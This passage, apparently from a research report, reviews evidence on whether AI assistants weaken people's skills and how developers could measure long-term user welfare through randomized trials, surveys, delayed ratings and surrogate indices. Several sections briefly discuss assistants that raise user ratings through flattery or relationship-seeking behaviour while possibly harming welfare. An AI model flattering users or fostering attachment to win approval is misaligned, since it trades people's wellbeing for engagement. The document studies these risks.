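An unaided test is not enough to show that AI weakened people's abilities if they chose whether to use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. People who used AI consistently performed better with it than they did alone afterwards. In the last phase, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, which would produce a similar gap even if the help did no harm. Randomly assigning who can use AI avoids this problem.

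### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to work with or without an AI assistant. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and the assistant could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

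Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how.

The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

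| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

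The 12 people who relied on AI most heavily averaged about 33%, while the other 12 averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who had no AI. This suggests that AI help need not reduce learning if people use it to understand the work. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that only the average effect of AI can be read as causal, because the researchers did not assign people to these ways of using it. Engineers who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning from the start.

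The engineers in the AI group missed a chance to learn something new rather than losing knowledge they already had. They took the quiz a few minutes later, so it can't show whether they would have caught up within a month.

### Fractions and reading

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and her co-authors report three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Everyone solved a series of problems, and about half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It was already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

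| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first version is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. This removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second version, everyone took a short unaided test first, and the gap shrank to six points. The six-point gap is still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping is not.

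Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so these results need another explanation. One possibility is that people who had help missed out on practice, since the comparison group had just worked through the earlier problems alone and had seen the solution to any they got wrong. Another is that they made less effort, since participants received the same pay whatever they answered and could skip any problem. The researchers suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder.

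In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. These participants later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, and those who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but that test had only three easy problems and may have missed differences in ability or motivation.

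The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, but some evidence suggests that a loss can last longer. Caosun and Aral cite a trial by Barcaui in which students who had used ChatGPT for learning remembered significantly less 45 days later than those who had not.

### Answers and hints at school

Bastani and colleagues tested whether the assistant's behaviour makes a difference in a 2025 trial with 839 high-school students in Turkey. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes the design. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups of students to practise mathematics online with ordinary GPT-4, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to tutor them without giving direct answers, or with no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

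Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on the exam. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in the GPT-4 group would rank at about the 42nd percentile of the group without AI. Students who used the tutor scored 0.01 standard deviations lower than the group without AI, which is practically no difference.

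Both versions used the same model, so the tutor's instructions must account for the difference. This makes the trial more relevant to how developers should design assistants than most of the other experiments, which compare AI with no AI. However, the hints only prevented a loss. The students did not show the large gain in ability that coaching produced in the invented 20-task example.

Other trials have found gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Here too, people chose how to use the assistant, so although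 access caused the average gain, the way people used it may not have caused the difference between them.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. It also cites research in which ChatGPT's hints improved learning about as much as hints written by people. In British classrooms, human tutors supervising Google's LearnLM as it taught mathematics approved the vast majority of its messages without editing them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports promising immediate results from that trial, but it did not measure lasting effects on learning.

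Better work is also a poor sign of better learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT significantly improved the essays of 117 participants but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

### Do experienced doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it regularly. According to ThePrint, all the doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

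The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this drop. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and thought that overreliance on AI might partly explain it.

A comparison of two periods can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed between them. The number of procedures had risen, for example, and some experts suspected fatigue. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, which is lower than their rate before they had AI. But in two randomized trials described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI raised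 detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen enough to cancel this benefit, or the later examinations differed in some other way.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

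| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Given the confidence intervals, a fall as large as the one in the earlier study is unlikely. Six doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two did about the same.

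Both studies may be right, because they tested doctors at different times. Budzyń and colleagues studied unaided examinations by doctors who were still using AI in others. Pedersen and colleagues, who removed the AI completely, suggest that the loss may disappear once AI use stops. They also cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. Doctors could lose a habit of looking less carefully faster than they would regain a lost skill.

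But the Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss. It had no comparison group, and less experienced doctors would normally improve over the roughly 17 months between its first and last phases. If AI had slowed that improvement, their results could still have looked stable. The trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had become worse at finding those. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, but the effects of AI and experience are hard to separate in that study too.

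### A year with an AI planning system

Caosun and Aral cite a study of cancer specialists that examines more closely how experts change. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed a hospital system's first 12 months with software that drafts radiotherapy plans, which must direct enough radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. The researchers worked with 42 doctors, physicists, planners and administrators through 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff described their thinking as they worked.

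Planning became 15% faster, and staff grew more confident. But one planner who used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. Around the sixth month, vague worries became more specific reports of decline, and by the ninth month at least three planners said they had become slower at planning by hand. One doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers asked a couple of planners to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to.

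That exercise was informal, and the study had no comparison group. Staff also judged their own decline, and the researchers changed the system during the year by adding information about colleagues' earlier decisions. The study is good evidence of what the staff noticed and of how it might not appear in the hospital's performance figures. It can't show how much skill they lost or whether the software was responsible.

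Which part of the job AI takes over may also matter. King's College London describes research in which radiotherapy staff were overwhelmingly positive about AI that drafted outlines of healthy organs and left correction and judgment to them. The research examined their attitudes but did not test their skills.

### When using AI lowers later output

Caosun and Aral's model shows how a loss of skill could develop over years. As before, $S$ is the worker's skill, $u$ the share of work handed to the AI tool, $\alpha$ the tool's own contribution, $\beta$ its dependence on the worker's skill and $\gamma$ the diminishing returns to delegation. If $\bar S$ is the worker's potential and $\kappa$ is the speed of learning and forgetting, skill changes at the rate

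$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa(1-u)(\bar S - S) - \kappa u S.$$

The first term is the skill people gain from the work they still do themselves, and the second is the skill they lose by handing work over. At the earlier rate of 0.3 a year, a worker who stops using AI takes about 2.3 years to recover half of the lost skill.

Whether AI lowers output in the long run depends largely on $\alpha$. The table sets $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the worker's potential to 1, so output without AI is also 1. It assumes that the decision-maker discounts the future at 10% a year.

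| Tool's own contribution ($\alpha$) | Best policy for the person deciding | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | Do not use it | 1 |
| Between 0.75 and 1.25 | Delegate some work | Below 1 |
| Between 1.25 and 2.75 | Delegate some work | Above 1 |
| 2.75 or more | Delegate everything | Above 1 |

With $\alpha$ at 1.5, for instance, the worker delegates 37.5% of the work. Output jumps to 1.42 and then settles at 1.05, even though skill has fallen by more than a third.

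The range in which AI lowers later output is wider for someone who plans less far ahead, running from about 0.47 to 1.53 for a manager with a three-year horizon. The fall can also take a long time to appear. In the earlier example with $\alpha$ at 1, output stays above its original level for almost seven years, so a firm that measured only output would record a success throughout that time.

When the tool helps weaker workers more than skilled ones ($\beta$ below 1), the cycle of delegation and skill loss described earlier can permanently divide a workforce. In one example, where everyone has a potential of 5, workers who start with a skill below about 1.67 end with zero skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. Caosun and Aral conclude that firms should be careful about giving such tools to junior staff before they have learned the basics.

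These results depend on the assumption that using AI always displaces practice and never teaches anything. Contractor and Reyes's trial contradicts this for people who ask for explanations, and Caosun and Aral say their results do not apply to such uses. The model also leaves out new skills people may gain, such as judging AI output. Its rates of learning and forgetting are illustrative, and the Norwegian colonoscopy results give no sign of a slow recovery.

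### When losing a skill does no harm

Losing a skill, such as long division, may do no harm if a tool reliably replaces it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

Calculators are an encouraging precedent, but they do only part of a mathematical problem. Students still have to decide what to calculate, whereas an AI assistant can make that decision too. Some skills are needed to learn others. Grace Liu and her co-authors argue that students who have not mastered fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do every fraction for them.

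An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that a decline in doctors' own skill at colonoscopy may not matter if AI finds more cancers overall, but that an unsupervised AI could repeat the same mistake on a massive scale. Sánchez reports that doctors read scans much less accurately when an AI gave them wrong suggestions, and that training in AI did not fully protect doctors from being misled. A doctor who is there to catch the AI's errors needs to keep the skill, even if the AI is better on average.

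### Do people notice what they are losing?

People can misjudge what AI help does for them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioural study in which tasks done with AI felt shorter than they were because they took less effort. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) warns that workers may not notice how much of their thinking they are handing over to AI. A student who rates answers by how easy they make an exercise may therefore give higher ratings to answers that teach them less.

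The skill studies offer only indirect evidence that help people value weakens their own abilities. In the second fractions experiment, most of the people who had an assistant used it mainly to get answers, and they later did worst. But nobody had promised them any benefit from learning fractions, so taking the answers was sensible. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of STEM college students, who have more reason to learn. In that survey, 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

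Professionals often see the risk. ThePrint reports a survey of American healthcare workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. Yet daily use among doctors had risen from 10% to 38% in a year. This fits Caosun and Aral's model, in which even a worker who foresees the loss may accept it for the early gains.

A few of the cancer specialists whom Ehsan and colleagues followed found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the software. Another started a weekly bet in which the team guessed what plan the software would produce, and whoever came closest won a coffee. Most of their colleagues did not practice in these ways, and the hospital did not require them to.

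## How could long-term welfare be measured?

The most direct way to measure an assistant's effect on long-term welfare is to randomly assign people to different versions of it and follow them for months. Such studies are slow and may need thousands of participants, so researchers also try to predict late outcomes from early measurements. Before using either approach, researchers must decide what counts as welfare, over what period to assess it, and what to compare the assistant with.

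### Choosing what to measure

Philosophers usually group accounts of welfare into three kinds. According to the first, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, and according to the second, to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to the third, some things, such as health, skill and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them.

Suppose a student spends a term on a programming course with one of two assistants. The numbers are invented.

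| After one term | Assistant that writes the code | Assistant that coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily mood (0–10) | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Free evenings a week | 4 | 2 |
| Unaided test score (0–100) | 45 | 75 |

The assistant that writes the code was better if feelings are what matter, and the coach was better if skill is an important good in itself. If what matters is getting what you want, the answer depends on what the student wanted. A student who took the course only because the degree required it got what they wanted from the finished code, but a student who hopes to write games for a living did not, even though every measurement is the same for both.

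Each account of welfare also needs further detail. Anderson and colleagues mention athletes who are in pain while they train but proud of a personal record. Even someone who measures welfare only by feelings has to decide whether to count the pain or the pride.

How long a study should run depends on the outcome it measures. A change in mood can pass within a day, while the student may not need to program unaided until the following year. Anderson and colleagues note that people get used to improvements in their lives, so a study that ends early can mistake a temporary gain for a lasting one.

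The right comparison depends on who will use the result. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant should compare those two. A school deciding whether to allow assistants needs a group of students without one, and a family that could afford a tutor should compare the assistant with a tutor.

### Assigning assistants at random

Online companies already run many randomized experiments, but rarely for long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but at least seven of the platforms have tested individual features for three months or more.

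In a test lasting over a year, Facebook stopped sending some users notifications that were unlikely to interest them. At first these users spent less time on Facebook than the comparison group, but after a year they spent more, which an experiment of a few weeks would have missed.

Comparing people who are given an assistant with people who aren't is hard, because anyone in the comparison group can open a free one. Suppose 90% of the people who are given an assistant use one, but so do 70% of the people who aren't. The experiment has changed the behaviour of only 20% of participants. If using an assistant lowers those people's welfare by 0.25 standard deviations, the average welfare of the two groups will differ by only 0.05 standard deviations. Developers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same assistant and randomly varying how it behaves.

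### Taking the product away

Researchers can also pay some of a product's existing users to stop using it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), researchers asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61% would do it for less than $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people either to leave Facebook for $102 or to keep using it.

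In one study, people who left Facebook for four weeks gained about an hour a day. They spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family, and their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarized. Afterward, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group did.

Whether Facebook benefits its users depends on how welfare is defined. People felt better without it but lost some knowledge. They had also asked for money to leave, which suggests that they wanted what it gave them. But after time away they valued Facebook less, and Allcott and colleagues infer that standard methods may overstate how much users gain from it. A company that relied on what users would pay would have missed this change.

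The experiment left out the 39% who wanted more money, and they may have been the most attached. It also measured the effect of one person leaving while their friends stay, which could differ from the effect of a whole group leaving.

Someone who has lost a skill while relying on an assistant may do worse at first when the assistant is taken away, even if they would have been better off never having used it. Researchers who stopped measuring after four weeks could wrongly conclude that the assistant had been good for that person. Withdrawal experiments are therefore better suited to studying mood and use of time, which can adjust within weeks, than skills that take years to rebuild.

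### Repeated surveys

Short surveys, sent to people's phones every few days, record how people feel without relying on their memory of the past month. Longer questionnaires cover more of life but are better used less often. Anderson and colleagues suggest two established ones, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing.

Using both kinds can distinguish a brief effect from a lasting one. For example, relationship-seeking AI would have looked beneficial if Kirk and colleagues had relied only on the mood ratings they collected around each conversation.

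Frequent questions are a burden, however, and people who report their mood every day may start to pay more attention to it. Surveys also can't show a loss that people haven't noticed. Denton and colleagues add that diaries and long-running panels are hard to extend to large numbers of people.

### Asking for the rating again later

A delayed rating is a person's second judgment of an answer, made after acting on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* presents a method for collecting such ratings and reports results from a small trial. The research team, at the University of Notre Dame, built a browser extension called BITE that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

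When a user talks to one of these assistants, a language model checks which of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, the conversation fits. If one fits, a small form appears, and the user rates the answer on five-point scales for qualities such as usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. The extension then checks the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording. For example, someone who asked about cheap destinations might receive a booking confirmation a few days later. The extension shows them the original answer again, and they say whether it influenced the booking and how they would rate it now.

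BITE measures the similarity between a conversation and an email by dividing the number of different words they share by the number of different words in the two combined. It matches the two only if the result exceeds 0.5. If the conversation contains 300 different words and the email 100, the result can't be higher than one third, even if the conversation includes every word of the email. The extension would therefore miss many emails that followed from a long conversation. The researchers acknowledge that matching by shared words can overlook related events.

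Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 182 conversations, 69% of which were about homework. Accuracy ratings were among those that changed most. One participant had been certain about a policy because an assistant had described it, then learned from another source that the policy no longer existed. Another raised their rating of an answer after reading several papers on the subject.

The results for trust are unclear. The paper states that trust increased, and that 80% of the changes were increases. But it defines the change as the first rating minus the later one and gives an average of +0.38 for trust, which would mean that trust fell. Either way, a sample of eight frequent users can't show how trust changes among users in general. The trial does show that people sometimes revise their ratings after acting on an answer, and that researchers can collect those revisions during everyday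 use.

Delayed ratings can still be misleading. Good advice can turn out badly, as when someone takes a sensible job at a company that later fails, and the person may then blame the advice. Over many users, this bad luck should roughly cancel out between two versions of an assistant. But people may also never discover that the advice was wrong, and a larger sample would not solve this problem, because their delayed ratings would reflect the harm no better than their initial ones.

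Regret is a narrower measure than a second rating, and researchers can sometimes observe it in what people do, such as returning a product. BITE had no such record of outcomes, so it could not distinguish whether a changed rating reflected better judgment or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was.

### Tests, usage records and simulated users

A test of unaided performance can detect a loss of skill but doesn't measure how much that skill matters to the person, so researchers also need to know the person's goals. Taking a test also gives the person a little practice, which can alter later results. Researchers can check for this by giving an early test to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' results at the end.

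Usage records are easy to collect and cover every user, but more use can be a good or a bad sign. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which the search engine Bing deliberately showed some people less relevant results. These people put more effort into refining their searches, and gradually came back less often. Anyone who took the extra searching as a sign of satisfaction would have concluded that the worse results were better. Someone reading an assistant's usage records could likewise mistake dependence for satisfaction when users keep coming back.

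Developers can use simulated users, usually language models playing a person, to try thousands of conversations in a day, including ones too dangerous to try with real people. These simulations can show how an assistant behaves towards a desperate or easily led user, but not how a year with that assistant would change a real person, because the developer has to decide in advance how the simulated person changes. The lending simulators had the same weakness, since each could reveal only the kinds of harm its designers had built in.

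A developer could test a simulator against a finished trial. For example, Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of relationship-seeking AI, so a simulator whose users did not would be a poor guide to longer periods.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that researchers use to predict an outcome they can't yet observe. For example, doctors use the size of a tumour to predict survival. A single early measurement often misses part of a treatment's long-term effect, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several.

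Their method uses two sets of data. The older set contains early measurements $S$, such as test scores, background facts $X$, such as age, and the late outcome $Y$. From it, researchers estimate the *surrogate index*, which is the late outcome to expect for someone with given early measurements:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

The newer set comes from an experiment too recent to have late outcomes. Researchers calculate the index for each participant. The treated group's average minus the control group's is the predicted long-term effect.

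Suppose that in older records, each extra point on a quiz after six weeks predicts 0.6 more points on an exam a year later, and each extra hour of weekly practice predicts 2 more points. In a new experiment, a coaching assistant raises quiz scores by 5 points and practice by one hour a week. The predicted effect on the exam is 0.6 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 5 points.

The prediction is correct only under three assumptions.

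- *Unconfoundedness*: within the experiment, nothing that affects the outcomes also decided who got which assistant, once researchers allow for the background facts. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: the assistant affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. If coaching also discourages some students in a way that neither the quiz nor the practice hours reveal, and this costs them 2 points on average, the true effect is 3 points instead of 5.
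- *Comparability*: the early measurements predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data. If the older records come from a time before assistants, an hour of practice may have taught students more than it does now. If it is now worth 0.5 points instead of 2, the true effect is 3.5 points.

Athey and colleagues point out that the two sets of data can't be used to test surrogacy, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. They therefore tried the method on a Californian job-training experiment whose nine-year results they already had. They set aside the late outcomes for Riverside and predicted them using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Employment, earnings and welfare payments over the first 18 months were enough to estimate the nine-year effect closely. The standard error of the estimated effect on employment was also 35% smaller than when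 they used the actual late outcomes.

The method has also worked in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes an experiment in which estimates from the index were indistinguishable, after the first month, from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by the revenue they brought in during the first one to six months, without the index, did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

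Assistants are a harder case than a training course that ends, because people keep using an assistant after the early measurements and it keeps affecting them. Sigerson and colleagues note that any permanent change to a digital service breaks the surrogacy assumption for this reason.

Hidden differences between people can also bias estimates. Someone with plenty of free time may use a service heavily now and still be using it next year, although the early use did not cause the later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index then overestimates long-term effects, even if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through what was measured early. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method that accounts for such differences. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at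 the music service Pandora, several standard ways of correcting for hidden differences still gave biased estimates, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

The experts at the workshop therefore preferred to build an index from past experiments. This requires at least as many long experiments as the index has early measurements, and few organizations have enough. Chance can also make early and late results seem related even if the treatment did nothing. For example, if one group happens to contain unusually contented people, both its early and late results will look good. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's participants in two, then estimating the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

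### When a better early sign means a worse outcome

After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

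Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves an early measurement that normally goes with a good outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. This can happen in at least three ways, and each could apply to user ratings.

The treatment may cause harm in a separate way, as the heart drugs did. For example, if a developer raises ratings by making the assistant more flattering, the flattery can do harm that the ratings don't show.

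Alternatively, the early measurement and the outcome may have a common cause. People whose lives are going well may give higher ratings and also be happier a year later. Raising their ratings would then not make them happier, and if that took a little more flattery, it could do harm overall.

Average ratings can also rise while average welfare falls if the gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose a new version raises the ratings of 60 users by one point each and lowers the ratings of 40 others by one point each, so the average rating rises by 0.2. The 60 users ask for recipes and trivia, and a one-point change in their ratings corresponds to a change of 0.1 points in welfare. The same change in rating corresponds to a full point of welfare for the other 40, who ask about their marriages. Average welfare therefore changes by (60 × 0.1 − 40 × 1) ÷ 100 = −0.34, even though each user's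 rating and welfare moved in the same direction.

Most experts at the workshop thought that early results rarely point the wrong way in practice. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments, and *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the speed of short tests is worth the loss of reliability. Microsoft's researchers looked for an experiment with a significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

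These companies mostly used an early measurement of engagement or revenue to predict the same quantity later. Early ratings could likewise predict later ratings well, but that wouldn't show whether they predict skill, health or friendships, and two months is a short period for measuring changes in those.

The exceptions are also close to the case of assistants, because flattery, like clickbait, is a matter of quality that people may reward at first. According to Sigerson and colleagues, short-term effects reverse more often when a company changes the quality of what people see. Facebook switched off some of its checks on low-quality posts, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made the opposite change, making videos it classed as trashy less prominent. Watch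 time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was above the comparison group's.

Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

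Anderson and colleagues propose scoring individual answers for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether the answer invites the user to consider another person's point of view. These scores would be surrogates too, and researchers would have to test them against later outcomes before relying on them.

### How many people a study needs

To compare the averages of two equal groups, researchers need about

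$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

people in each group. Here $d$ is the smallest difference they want to detect, in standard deviations. For a test at the 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. With $d$ = 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.05², or about 6,270 people per group. If 30% drop out, the researchers must recruit 6,270 ÷ 0.7, or about 8,960.

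| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | With 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 560 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 8,960 |

A difference of 0.05 is small. A random person from the better-off group would be doing better than a random person from the other group about 51.4% of the time. A difference this small may still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users, especially if the harm is concentrated in a few of them.

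Measuring everyone at the start reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation between them existed before the study. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the starting score removes 49% of the variance, so about 3,200 people per group are enough. Kirk and colleagues made this adjustment, which helps explain how a trial of 2,028 people could estimate an effect on emotional health to within 0.05 standard deviations. A trial that precise has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations.

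Rare harms can only be detected in far larger studies than common ones. To detect a rise from one case in 1,000 people to two in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 people per group. Reports from users, doctors and families are a more realistic way to find such cases, although they can't show how many would have occurred without the assistant.

### Who drops out and who is harmed

Recruiting extra people keeps a study large enough when some leave, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose an assistant lowers the welfare of 10% of its users by one standard deviation and has no effect on the rest, so the average loss is 0.1 standard deviations. If half of the harmed people quit the study and nobody else does, the average loss among those who remain is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053, which understates the true average by nearly half.

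In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 89% of participants finished, which is a high rate. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the missing 11% could in principle move a group's average anywhere within an 11-point range. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is only one point, so researchers can't rule it out without assuming something about the people who left. The best remedy is to pay participants for the final survey whether or not they still use the assistant.

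Averages can also hide harm among people who stay. An average loss of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone is slightly worse off, or that 10% of people have lost 0.5 standard deviations and the rest nothing. If researchers can identify the 10% in advance, they need only about 63 such people in each group to detect the larger loss. A study with 630 people per group would include that many, whereas detecting the average loss would take about ten times as many people. But researchers who look at 20 kinds of people after the fact should expect to find one apparent effect by chance, so they need to specify who is vulnerable before they see the results.

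### Tracing an effect to one behaviour

A developer could reliably find that people were worse off and still not know what to change. Denton and colleagues add that such findings usually come too late to shape the model. The clearest way to learn what to change is to randomly vary a single behaviour in one model.

Testing several strengths of the behaviour helps, since the effect may not increase steadily. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the AI most engaging, and became most attached to it, when it was moderately relationship-seeking, at +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 it put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, so they would have learned little about the products people were using if they had tested only the two extremes.

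Developers also replace their models every few months, so a year-long study may test several models. Sigerson and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem, because the final result reflects the whole sequence of changes. Researchers can keep one model throughout, as Kirk and colleagues did for a month, but after a year the result would apply to a model that few people still used. Or they can let the model change but keep the difference between the groups constant, for example by giving only one group's assistant a fixed instruction. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating the same well-being tests after each major update, which would also show whether the instruction still had its intended effect.

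Linking conversations to people's later lives requires sensitive data. BITE keeps the user's browsing history on their own computer. When a follow-up rating is due, the user can agree or refuse to share the history between the original conversation and the related email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted more control, such as choosing individual pages. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They also reply to critics that optimizing for engagement can affect people's lives too, and that companies already do it without anyone checking the results.

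Volunteers may differ from other users, so the findings may not apply to everyone. But if people consent before random assignment, the comparison between groups remains fair.

### A study that combines the methods

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant should coach people who are learning to program or write the code they ask for. It recruits 17,920 adults who say they want to be able to program without help, and assigns half to a version that coaches and half to a version that writes the code. Both versions use the same model and differ only in one instruction. Before the study starts, the developer tests both on simulated users to find dangerous or useless replies.

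The researchers choose a one-year horizon and two main outcomes, unaided programming skill and life satisfaction. They also record what each person wants from learning to program so they can judge the result by that person's own goals.

| Time | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Start | Programming test without AI, life satisfaction, personal goals |
| Throughout | Ratings of two random conversations a month, on the day and again four weeks later |
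| Throughout | A two-question mood survey once a week, sent to a random quarter of participants |
| Throughout | Counts of requests for code and for explanations, with no conversation text |
| Six weeks | A short programming test for a random half of participants |
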